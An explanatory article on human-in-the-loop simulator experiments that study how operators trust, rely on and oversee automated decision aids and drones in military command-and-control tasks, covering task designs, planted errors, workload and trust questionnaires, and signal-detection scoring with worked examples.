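# Human-machine teaming experiments in simulators: how operators trust and oversee autonomous systems in command-and-control tasks

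## What is a human-in-the-loop experiment on human-machine teaming?

In a human-in-the-loop experiment, a real person works with a machine in a running simulation, and researchers measure what the two do together. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, use these experiments to study human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems each do part of a task and adjust to the other. Much of this research concerns command and control, the military work of directing forces, which involves assessing the situation, choosing actions, assigning them and following their progress. The automated system might be a program that suggests a plan, a group of drones that fly themselves, or a missile battery that can pick its own targets. The operator is the person who works with or supervises the system.

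*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a typical case. The operator sits at a monitor that shows an aerial map, a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. A program named the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the operator has 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B. The Recommender is wrong in one mission out of four. The screen shows everything the operator needs to check the proposal: how long each vehicle would take, how easily others would spot it, how much fuel it would use, how much each of these factors matters in that mission, and any conditions that change the figures, such as rain along the route. In this experiment, 131 undergraduates each made the choice 200 times in a two-hour session. Their correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average.

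### Why researchers use a simulator

Researchers run these experiments in simulators mainly because they can control the errors. In the vehicle task, they wrote every mistake in advance. The Recommender overlooked a condition that mattered, misjudged the size of its effect, or did both. The researchers also added harmless mistakes to a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, so that participants could not simply reject any advice that contained a mistake. Because the researchers had set the rules for which vehicle was best, every mission had a known right answer. In real operations, the right answer is seldom known. A crew that holds its fire on an unknown aircraft may wait months for an inquiry to identify it, and may never find out what it was.

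A simulator also lets researchers repeat the same events with one thing changed. In the vehicle task, each set of four participants worked through the missions in the same order, but only two of the four saw a note on how confident the Recommender was. If the pairs behaved differently, the note was the likely cause.

A machine that failed once in a thousand missions would produce, on average, 0.2 failures in a session of 200 missions. The researchers set the Recommender to be right 75 percent of the time partly so that they would have enough errors to analyse. As a result, participants met errors far more often than the users of a fielded system would probably tolerate.

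Nobody gets hurt when a participant makes a mistake in a simulator. To add some sense of risk, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, labelled each mission as low or high risk and made mistakes on high-risk missions cost participants more of their bonus. But a smaller bonus, out of a maximum of 30 Australian dollars, is a weak substitute for the stakes they had in mind, which range from damaged equipment to deaths.

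Another argument for simulation comes from engineers who test autonomous spacecraft, and it also applies to military decision aids. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which people don't trust new systems enough to test them extensively, but have no good grounds to trust them without extensive tests. Simulation avoids this problem because people can start testing a system in it before they trust the system.

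### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase causes confusion because engineers and policymakers use it for different things.

For engineers, the loop is the cycle between a simulation and whatever they are testing. Hobbs and colleagues describe connecting a spacecraft's processor to a simulator. The simulator sends the processor an observation, the processor sends back an action, and the simulator works out what happens next before the cycle repeats. Recorded data would not work because the processor's actions could not change what came after. A human-in-the-loop experiment puts a person in the processor's place. The vehicle task is a modest example because each mission ends with a single choice and the next one starts fresh, so the participant gets back only a message about who was right.

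In policy, the phrase describes who has authority. A human is "in the loop" when the machine may not act until a person approves, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978 that makes this difference exact. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces it. At level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it picks an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017), a student thesis, predicts that a person in charge of several uncrewed vehicles will work on the loop, but an experiment on such a person would still be a human-in-the-loop experiment.

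US policy does not specifically require a human to be in the loop or on the loop. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) says that the design of these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording allows weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. The directive exempts some of them from its special senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) notes that the Aegis system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air defence system both have several modes with different levels of autonomy. The same crew may therefore be in the loop in one mode and on the loop in another.

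"Appropriate" judgment has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A draft law that a Senate committee finished on June 10, 2026 tries to define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise the system, interrupt it and take manual control, and that they receive adequate data to monitor it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to the hardly more definite "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

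The two meanings are connected because a policy that puts a person in or on the loop assumes that the person can do something useful there, and human-in-the-loop experiments test that assumption. For example, the 2023 directive requires a weapon's controls to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to give clear feedback on the state of the system. Whether a given display achieves this depends on how people understand it, which can't be settled by writing a directive.

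### The basic concepts

Supervisory control means setting goals for automated systems, watching them and stepping in when needed, instead of steering them by hand. An operator might give four drones an area to search, let them find their own routes, and redirect one that drifts towards a defended airfield. Tsamados and colleagues divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The vehicle task covers only a small part of this work, and its participants do no planning or instructing. They work with a decision aid, which is automation that recommends a choice for the operator to accept or reject.

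Researchers commonly divide what automation can do into four stages. In a ship's air defence, the machine may:

- gather information, as when a radar picks up a contact, meaning any object that the sensors detect;
- analyse it, for instance by estimating from speed and height that the contact is a missile;
- recommend a choice, such as which interceptor to fire;
- act, by firing it.

The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) defines it as rising when the machine gets more authority or takes over later stages. A system that fires unless the crew objects has a higher degree of automation than one that only highlights fast contacts on a screen.

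Researchers measure trust and reliance separately. Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that the automation will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is how the operator uses the automation. A sonar operator may have little trust in a program that labels contacts but accept its labels anyway because there are forty contacts and no time to check them. Another may trust the program and still check each label because one mistake could sink a ship. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists the risk of the decision and the operator's own skill among the factors besides trust that influence reliance. High trust scores on a questionnaire therefore don't show that operators followed the automation's advice.

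Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the automation performs in a given situation. If a ship-recognition program performs badly in fog, an operator with calibrated trust would check its answers then and rely on it in clear weather. Poor calibration leads operators to accept wrong advice (misuse) or reject correct advice (disuse). A crew misuses automation when it fires on an airliner that the computer has labelled hostile. An example of disuse is an operator overruling a program that recommends the faster boat and sending a slower one to a sinking ship.

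Automation bias is one possible cause of misuse. Tatasciore and colleagues quote a definition of it as using an aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, an officer might accept the label "hostile" on the screen without checking the aircraft's height or identification signal. If the label is correct, no misuse has occurred, and nobody will notice the habit until the machine makes a mistake. This is a good reason for researchers to plant errors.

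Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The Patriot system, which has fired on friendly forces, is the standard cautionary example. Tsamados and colleagues cite a US Army investigation that found that "operators commonly lose situational awareness of air tracks", the computer's records of where each aircraft is and where it is heading. The investigation also blamed missing training standards and unclear procedures for autonomous operation.

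Workload is the mental effort a task demands, compared with what the operator can give. Watching one drone on a quiet patrol takes little effort, but when three drones report possible targets in the same minute, the operator may not have enough attention to check any of them properly. Automation usually lowers workload, but an operator with little to do can lose track of events. Hancock and colleagues call this trade-off "overly simplified", because in some experiments operators with more automation performed no worse when it failed.

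### Where the research came from and who pays for it

The field began after the Second World War with the question of which jobs to give to people and which to machines. In 1951 Fitts published a list of what each does better. The list led to a fixed division of labour, which suited a period when machines mostly took over physical work. Computers then began to take over decisions too. Sheridan's model of supervisory control, from the 1970s, described a person who controls a process through a computer. By the late 1980s Hancock, Parasuraman, Rouse and others were proposing that the division of labour shift from moment to moment with the demands on the operator.

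As Parasuraman recalls in Hancock and colleagues, that idea had little experimental evidence behind it until the US Navy paid for a programme on intelligent cockpits. Interest later spread to people who supervise uncrewed vehicles, which is the setting of many experiments today. The newest systems are AI planning tools that draft courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, where and when. These tools often use large general-purpose models, which operators instruct in ordinary language and whose output can vary from one run to the next. Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision in Sheridan's sense fits such systems poorly and that teaming fits them better, though researchers disagree about the word "teaming". Meanwhile, Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that the US president had directed the armed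 forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

Defence money pays for much of the research, and military laboratories often work with universities. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group produces its own studies, such as *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (2017), and its scientists co-wrote the paper on the 2025 vehicle experiment with psychologists from the University of Western Australia and elsewhere. In Britain, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, from the University of Southampton and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, interviewed drone pilots about when they step in during highly automated flight. NATO brings researchers from its member countries together in study groups.

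Grants for these experiments can be small. The University of Western Australia's grant record for *Adapting the Transparency of Autonomous Systems to Optimise Human-Autonomy Teaming* lists 92,564 Australian dollars from the US Office of Naval Research for two years of work. An earlier record, for the university's *Investigating automation transparency effects on UXV command and control*, lists 24,190 from DST Group. Budgets of this size pay for more testing with students at desktop monitors than with naval crews in a full-size mock-up. In a DST Group project plan, the student experiments are a first step, intended to produce guidelines for designing such displays and for testing them on serving military operators in more realistic simulators.

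### Does the operator catch the machine's mistakes?

In the vehicle task, participants rejected 72 to 73 percent of the Recommender's wrong choices. They accepted 85 to 91 percent of its correct ones, depending on what the screen showed them.

At these rates, the Recommender is wrong in 25 of every hundred missions. The participant catches about 18 of those errors and lets 7 through. The Recommender is right in the other 75, but the participant turns 7 to 11 of those into errors by overruling it or running out of time. Together they are right in 82 to 87 missions, compared with 75 for the Recommender alone.

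In 20 practice missions with no Recommender, the participants chose correctly 82 to 84 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the practice was short and came first, but it suggests that the machine added little to what they could do alone. That weakens the case for calling the result a success for human oversight. The conditions also made errors easier to catch. Training had warned the participants that the Recommender was only "reasonably reliable", they had no other task, and they learned after each mission whether it had been right.

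In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, the situation kept changing while participants worked. On average, people with an automated aid made correct decisions more often than people alone, but less often than the aid would have if nobody could overrule it. A commander who cared only about accuracy would therefore have let the aid decide without a person.

There can be other reasons to keep a person in the loop. Tsamados and colleagues distinguish control over performance, where a person corrects a malfunctioning system, from control for social and legal purposes, where the law requires a judgment from someone who can be held accountable for it. An experiment that scores choices as right or wrong is mainly relevant to the first kind. Even then, the overall score can be misleading, because an operator who accepts everything a very reliable machine recommends will score well but catch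 none of its errors. Researchers therefore count accepted mistakes and rejected good advice separately, and use signal-detection measures to distinguish good judgment from a general tendency to agree.

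## How are the simulated tasks built?

Researchers build these tasks in four main forms. The operator may make single decisions on separate trials, monitor a situation that keeps changing, do several unrelated jobs at once, or run a control station for several vehicles. Separate trials give researchers the most control over what each participant encounters. A control station is more like real work, but it makes it harder to tell why a participant did well or badly.

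### Single decisions on separate trials

In the simplest tasks, the operator sees a problem and some advice, makes a choice, and starts afresh with the next problem. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* places six of the studies it covers (35 percent) in a group where people respond to a machine's proposals. Participants in these studies chose plans for defending a base, checked a drone's mission plan for broken rules, or accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart.

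Nothing carries over between trials, so an early mistake doesn't make later problems harder, and researchers can compare how different people handled the same problem. This isolates how well people judge advice, but it doesn't test whether they notice a problem, because every trial asks for a decision. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public and a group of West Point cadets identified aircraft with an AI aid that was sometimes wrong. That design can reveal errors of commission, where a person follows wrong information, but not errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

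The University of Western Australia's vehicle task belongs to this family. The operator compares vehicles on time, discoverability (how easily others would spot the vehicle) and fuel, and a lower figure is better on all three capabilities. Each mission gives the capabilities percentage weightings that add up to 100. The right vehicle is the one that does better on the capabilities carrying most of the weight, regardless of the margin on each.

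Some weightings, such as 80, 10 and 10 percent, make a mission easy because the operator need only compare the vehicles on the capability worth 80 percent. With weights of 45, 45 and 10 percent, no single capability decides the choice, so the operator has to find the vehicle that is best on two of the three, which together carry either 90 or 55 percent of the weight. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 60 percent of the missions were of this harder kind.

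The figures on the map also need correcting for environmental factors such as rain or traffic. Four yellow symbols show these factors, each with a letter for the capability it affects, a plus or minus sign, and a number. A factor counts only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's route. A separate window lists all four factors in words, including the irrelevant ones. The screen also shows a mission statement to make the task look realistic, but it does not affect the answer.

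### A worked example

In an invented mission, the choice is between a drone and a boat, and the weightings are 45 percent for time, 45 for discoverability and 10 for fuel. According to the map, the drone would take 20 minutes and the boat 28. A thunderstorm on the drone's route adds 14 minutes. Fog on the boat's route cuts its discoverability from 42 to 34, below the drone's 38. The drone would use 30 units of fuel and the boat 45. The other two symbols lie off both routes, so the operator can ignore them.

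The Recommender takes the fog into account but misses the thunderstorm.

| Capability | Weighting | Drone, correct | Boat, correct | Drone, Recommender | Boat, Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 45% | 34 | 28 | 20 | 28 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 38 | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| Fuel | 10% | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Weight won | 100% | 10% | 90% | 55% | 45% |

The boat is much better on the correct figures, but the Recommender's figures show the drone as faster and using less fuel, so it becomes Plan A. The operator has 25 seconds to notice the storm, add 14 to 20, see that the boat is now faster, and choose Plan B. If time runs out, the program records a wrong answer.

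How easily the operator can spot the mistake depends on the display. The plainer version shows how much importance the Recommender gave each capability, but not its calculations. The fuller version shows each vehicle's score as a bar, with a symbol above it for every factor the Recommender counted. In this mission, the drone's time bar would read 20 and have no storm symbol above it. The operator would still have to compare the bar with the map to notice that something was missing.

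Small changes to the set-up can affect the results. Tatasciore and colleagues added a six-second preview of the weightings and factors so that participants could rate each mission's difficulty before any advice appeared. They also mixed the two displays instead of using each for a long run of missions. The fuller display then did not improve the accuracy of choices as it had in their earlier work. They suspected both changes, and when they undid them in a second experiment, the results came closer to the earlier ones.

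### How researchers plant the errors

The Recommender can also count a factor but get the size of its effect wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* gives the example of a factor that should add 14 minutes but adds only 10. In the invented mission, this mistake would put the drone's time at 30 minutes, slower than the boat's 28, so the Recommender would still correctly propose the boat. If it added only 4 minutes, it would put the drone at 24 and propose the wrong vehicle.

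Harmless errors like the 10-minute one are meant to stop participants from rejecting Plan A as soon as they see a flaw. They make this shortcut less accurate but don't remove it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the Recommender was wrong in 25 of every 100 missions and made harmless errors in about 7 or 8 of the others. A participant who used the fuller display, spotted every flaw and rejected Plan A each time would have been right in about 92 missions, compared with 75 for someone who always accepted Plan A. Spotting every flaw in 25 seconds is hard, but a participant who does it has little reason to work out whether the flaw matters.

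Two related experiments make the shortcut less useful. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* planted harmless errors in 17.5 percent of the missions where the system recommended the correct vehicle. After each choice, participants who had seen the system's figures had three seconds to say whether those figures were accurate. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, accepting good advice counted as a hit only if the participant also judged the accuracy of the information correctly. This test is stricter than most, because someone who accepts Plan A without checking the figures can't score full marks. Hit rates from that experiment therefore can't be compared directly with those from the others.

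In other tasks, the errors followed a pattern that participants could learn. The ship-recognition aid in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog.

When the task is to search for something, researchers have to plant the targets as well as the errors. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, researchers inserted artificial mines into sonar images of the seafloor and matched the noise and shadows to each scene, so they knew the number and type of mines. With unaltered recordings from a real search, they could have checked participants' answers only against what earlier searchers had found.

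### How researchers set and disclose reliability

The Recommender's reliability has ranged from 65 to 90 percent. Studies usually justify 75 percent by citing earlier research that found people more likely to rely on automation when it is right more than about 70 percent of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues used 80 percent, so each set of 50 missions contained only ten wrong recommendations, and each one a participant failed to reject lowered their correct rejection rate by ten percentage points.

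Participants rarely learn the automation's exact reliability. The instructions describe it in words, and participants find out more from the feedback after each mission. In the experiment that compared 65 with 90 percent reliability, the group with the less reliable automation heard that errors might be "relatively common", and the other group heard that they might happen "occasionally". These descriptions were accurate, but they make the result harder to interpret, because either the wording or the reliability participants experienced could have changed how they used the advice.

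In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the note on the Recommender's confidence is an exception. Participants learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 percent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent. The two labels appeared about equally often, which fits the overall figure of 75 percent.

The reliability percentages also differ in what they measure. At the 65 percent setting, a mission counts as a failure if the information contains any error, even a harmless one, so the Recommender picked the right vehicle more than 65 percent of the time. The 75 percent figure measures only how often it picked the right vehicle. Comparing results across papers by reliability requires checking which definition each paper uses.

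### Why the order of conditions matters

People get better at the vehicle task with practice. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants made faster correct decisions in their last 50 missions than in their first 50, and were better at telling good advice from bad. If everyone had used the new display last, the researchers might have mistaken the effect of practice for a benefit of the display, and if everyone had used it first, practice might have hidden a real benefit.

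The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means varying the order so that each condition comes early for some participants and late for others. That experiment compared three display conditions, and the researchers used all six possible orders. They also wrote three sets of 50 missions of similar difficulty and rotated them among the conditions, in case one set was easier.

When each participant sees only one condition, researchers can give participants in every condition the missions in the same order, as they did to test the confidence note. To compare 65 and 90 percent reliability, they also had to match the missions themselves. Of the 120 missions, 90 were identical at both levels, and 20 differed only in whether the Recommender got them right. The researchers wrote the other ten separately for each level to keep the overall difficulty the same.

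Counterbalancing spreads the effect of practice evenly but doesn't remove it. A display that helps only after some practice will look weak when researchers average over all the orders. Tatasciore and colleagues note that their participants were still improving when the session ended, so practised operators might use the displays differently.

### Continuous monitoring

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) used a simulation of submarine track management, the job of keeping track of other ships, or contacts. A submarine usually finds contacts by passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. It therefore knows only roughly where they are, and a hostile ship may be trying to deceive it. Participants monitored each contact's position and heading, classified it, marked the point at which it would pass closest to the submarine, and dived when necessary. Some did everything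 by hand, while others had automation that either recommended a classification or classified contacts by itself.

Late in the task, the automation started to get classifications wrong. Unlike the vehicle task, this one did not prompt participants to approve or reject particular answers, so they had to notice the failure while doing the rest of their work. Continuous monitoring tasks can test whether people notice when a machine that has worked well for a long time stops working, and what they do next.

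The drawback is that a failure can surprise each participant only once. A participant in the vehicle task may judge fifty wrong recommendations in a session, but someone who has met one unexpected failure will watch for another. Researchers therefore need many participants to learn much about how people respond to the first failure. In a similar air traffic control task, aircraft move along fixed routes on a map, and a second screen shows flight details and a log of recent actions. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested 204 students on this task, half with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one.

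Scoring is also less obvious when there are no separate trials. The Control Room Use Simulation Environment (CRUSE), which imitates several jobs in a submarine control room, compares operators' estimates with the simulator's record of where every vessel is. In *Augmenting complex and dynamic performance through mindfulness-based cognitive training*, participants combined information from sonar, the periscope cameras and a list of tracks to estimate each contact's position and movement. Every 20 seconds, the program measured how far these estimates were from the truth. It weighted the errors by the contact's course, range and behaviour, and by its priority, so that errors about a fishing boat and a warship did not count equally.

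The resulting score measures how good the operator's picture was, but it doesn't identify the cause of any errors. A poor score might come from trusting a bad sensor reading or from falling behind with too many contacts. In the vehicle task, researchers can separate bad advice from other causes because they know exactly what was wrong with the advice on every trial.

### Several jobs at once

Operators often have other work to do besides checking a machine. The Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB, was built to study this kind of load, and laboratories have used versions of it for more than 30 years. Comstock and Arnegard made the first at NASA in 1992. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, trace its history and introduce a new version of their own. The participant does four jobs at the same time, each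 loosely based on flying an aircraft:

- press the matching joystick button whenever one of four lights comes on;
- listen for a call sign, such as "NASA 504", and set the radio as the voice instructs;
- use the joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square;
- keep two draining fuel tanks at 2,000 units each by switching eight pumps on and off, some of which fail or shut down along the way.

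People with no flying experience can learn these jobs quickly, so researchers don't have to find pilots. Researchers can use the battery to isolate how people divide their attention and how automating one job affects the ones they still do by hand. But the jobs are unrelated. The fuel level has no bearing on the radio, for example, and there is no overall situation to understand. This is a serious limitation for studying command and control, where much of the work is fitting pieces of information together.

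Later versions mostly kept the four jobs but changed which ones the software could automate. NASA's original could automate the tracking and fuel jobs, but its 2011 update, MATB-II, could automate only tracking. OpenMATB, which Cegarra and colleagues wrote as free software so that other laboratories could add to it, can automate all four. But its basic version has no setting for the automation's reliability, so it is poorly suited to studying trust in flawed automation unless researchers add to the program.

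The Army version lets researchers set the reliability of each job's automation from 0 to 100, as versions from the US Air Force and Tennessee State University also do. What this number means may surprise someone who comes to it from the vehicle task. For the lights, the automation responds after a delay of

delay = time limit − (reliability × time limit ÷ 100).

With a ten-second limit and a reliability of 75, the automation in the lights job always presses the right button, but only after 2.5 seconds. The radio job works the same way, and in the tracking job the automation holds the circle at a steady distance from the target. In these jobs, "75 percent reliable" means that the automation performs imperfectly in the same way every time, whereas in the vehicle task it means right three times and wrong the fourth. Participants can see that the automation is slow, but in the lights and radio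 jobs it makes no errors for them to catch.

The Army version is more useful for studying which jobs the operator and the automation should each do, and when. Participants can switch the automation on or off for each job, and a flashing light can prompt them to switch it on when their performance drops. Researchers can also set the automation to take over a job when the participant's score falls below a set level, and the participant can't take it back until performance has settled. Vogl and colleagues present these forced handovers as new to the MATB. Researchers can use them to test directly the idea from the 1980s that the division of labour should shift with the demands on the operator.

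### Control stations for several vehicles

A control station puts the operator in charge of several vehicles operating at once. Students at the Gaming Research Integration for Learning Laboratory (GRILL) used software made for video games to build one for researchers at Florida Tech. The operator oversees two to four drones. Each follows a preset path over its own quarter of the map and can tell friends from enemies. The operator can take over any drone at any time, and it returns to its path afterwards. The designers also added realistic distractions.

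The control-station task mainly isolates how operators divide their attention among several similar machines. An operator who flies one drone by hand neglects the others, and an experiment can measure the effect of that neglect. The vehicle task and the MATB don't capture this very well, because the vehicle task presents one choice at a time and the MATB's jobs are all different.

Letting participants control the vehicles gives researchers less control over the experiment. If a participant flies a drone off its path, even for a minute, it may miss an enemy that other participants saw, so researchers can't compare their responses to that enemy. Preset paths limit this problem, but they also remove most of the planning that a real operator would do. Some researchers compromise by having a program propose plans, as in the base-defence experiments in the systematic review. Participants monitored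 and controlled land, sea and air vehicles, while the program based its plans on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. This keeps participants busy, and researchers can still score their decisions on the proposals as right or wrong.

### Realism, control and the number of participants

Fidelity is how closely a simulator resembles the real equipment, task and pressures. A simulator can be realistic in some ways and not others. GRILL says its drone station has high cognitive fidelity, meaning it requires the same sort of thinking as the real job, though it runs on an ordinary computer. The vehicle task has less cognitive fidelity. Its designers acknowledge that it leaves out the complex information and competing demands of real vehicle management, though in some versions they have given participants a second task with no automation.

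More realism usually means fewer participants. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed 73 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a small to medium difference between two displays, when everyone used both. A university can easily recruit 73 undergraduates. If the display were for a control-room team of six and the researchers compared whole teams, they would need 73 teams, or 438 people, by the same calculation. Recruiting that many trained submariners is hardly possible. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, Pond and colleagues, 2019) describes team research in CRUSE that is partly meant to inform later, higher-fidelity usability tests. If only one expert crew is available for such a test, researchers can learn whether experts find the simulator believable and where they get stuck, but they can't compare two designs statistically.

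Realistic settings can also interfere with measurement. In *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance*, Loft, Morrell and colleagues (2016) ran a track-management task with students and then tested expert submariners in a real submarine combat system. They measured situation awareness by asking questions during the work, waiting for the operator to accept each one first. Students took 2.18 seconds on average to accept a question. The experts took 20 seconds, in which time the situation could have changed. The experts who took longer also built more accurate pictures of the surrounding ships, perhaps because they put the job ahead of the questions, as a commander would want. Such delays make the method awkward to use in a working control room.

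Researchers can sometimes use realistic material and still control what it contains. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* uses a search task that researchers built with specialists in undersea threat detection from sonar recordings of practice missions. They inserted artificial objects that resembled real threats, so the seafloor was real and they knew where every target was. Before each session, they told participants which type of object mattered most, as real operators are told before a mission. But security rules prevented them from describing or showing the objects, so another laboratory can't rebuild the task exactly from the published account.

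## How do researchers measure trust and oversight?

Researchers can ask operators about the machine, record what they do with its advice, or attach sensors to their bodies. These measures often give conflicting results. Only the record of operators' decisions directly shows whether they caught the machine's mistakes, while the other measures are more useful for working out why they caught or missed them.

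### Questionnaires and ratings

Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports that the most cited one was published by Jian and colleagues in 2000. Participants rate their agreement with 12 statements about the system, some about trust and others about distrust. But a literature review that Patton cites found more than 30 measures of trust, so two papers that report "trust" may have measured different things. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) also cautions that surveys written for human colleagues or ordinary automation may miss what is particular to human-machine teams.

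Timing is another problem, because most researchers hand out the questionnaire between blocks of trials or at the end, by which time the participant's trust may have changed several times. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tried to get ratings closer to the moment of decision. Their 28 participants directed drones that searched for tornado survivors. They could change their trust rating, from 1 to 5, at any time by pressing a key, and a prompt reminded them 30 seconds after each rating. Participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud, which also interrupted them.

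Researchers measure workload in much the same way. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks participants after a task to rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. Each rating runs from 0 to 100. In the full version, participants also go through the 15 possible pairs of these six scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, and

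workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15.

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings. Either method gives one figure for the whole task, which can hide a brief spike in workload during a mostly quiet task. The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) measures workload during the task instead. A prompt appears at set intervals, and the operator presses a numbered key to show how hard they are working at that moment. Slow or missing answers can also be a sign of overload. However, answering the prompts adds slightly to the operator's workload.

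Workload ratings don't always change as much as performance does. When Hartzler and colleagues doubled the number of drones from four to eight and enlarged the search area, participants found 83 percent of the survivors, down from 91 percent. Their average effort rating rose from 51 to 57, an increase that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Recording what operators do

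The drone simulation also recorded whether participants checked the machine's recommendations. They could open a recommended flight path on the map before deciding, or accept or reject the recommendations unread. Participants opened 81 percent of the 841 sets of recommendations. When they decided without reading, they rejected 96 sets and accepted 23. Accepting unread was more common when a participant's latest trust rating was high, but the ratings had no meaningful correlation with how well the mission went.

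Response time is harder to interpret because an operator who accepts a recommendation in three seconds may have skipped the check or may be good at checking. Recording whether the operator opened the evidence, such as a map, helps distinguish the two, though it doesn't prove that the operator studied it.

Researchers often distinguish two kinds of reliance on alarms: acting when the alarm sounds, which they call compliance, and carrying on as normal when it stays silent. Patton reports that false alarms mainly make people respond to the alarm more slowly or not at all, while events the alarm misses make them keep checking during the silences, a difference that a single reliance score would hide.

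In studies of decision aids, researchers sort each trial by whether the advice was right and whether the operator accepted it. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. F is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, which equals 1 minus the correct rejection rate.

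An operator with no skill can get a perfect hit rate by accepting every recommendation, or a perfect correct rejection rate by rejecting every one. Signal detection theory separates skill from a general willingness to agree. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that the operator accepts any that seem sounder than a certain cut-off. Correct recommendations seem sounder on average, but the impressions overlap because some incorrect ones also seem sound.

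Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong advice make, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Researchers estimate both from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the operator tends to agree with the advice.

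The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of recommendations of that kind. If an operator accepts all 80 correct recommendations, H becomes 0.994. The correction can mislead when there are far more correct recommendations than wrong ones. An operator who blindly accepts 80 correct and 20 wrong recommendations gets a corrected d′ of about 0.54, despite not distinguishing between them at all.

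### A worked example

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Operator A accepts 72 of the correct recommendations and rejects 8 of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts 76 of the correct ones and rejects 12 of the wrong ones.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | H | F | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80 |
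| Operator B | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 | 88 |
| Blind acceptance | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | – | 80 |

For operator A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, which gives the d′ of 1.03. By that measure A has some skill, but A catches eight errors and overrules eight good recommendations, so the final score is the same as the machine would have achieved alone. Operator B is about as inclined to agree as A but much better at telling good advice from bad, and adds eight correct decisions.

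An operator improves on the machine's accuracy only if they overrule more wrong recommendations than right ones. This depends on the machine's reliability as well as the operator. If the machine were right 95 percent of the time and A's two rates stayed the same, A would catch two of its five errors but overrule nine or ten good recommendations, lowering the score from 95 to about 87. If the machine were right only 60 percent of the time, A would raise the score from 60 to 70. A's d′ is the same in all three cases, so researchers can't tell from a good d′ whether oversight is worthwhile. They have to compare the operator and machine as a team against the machine alone, at the real system's likely reliability.

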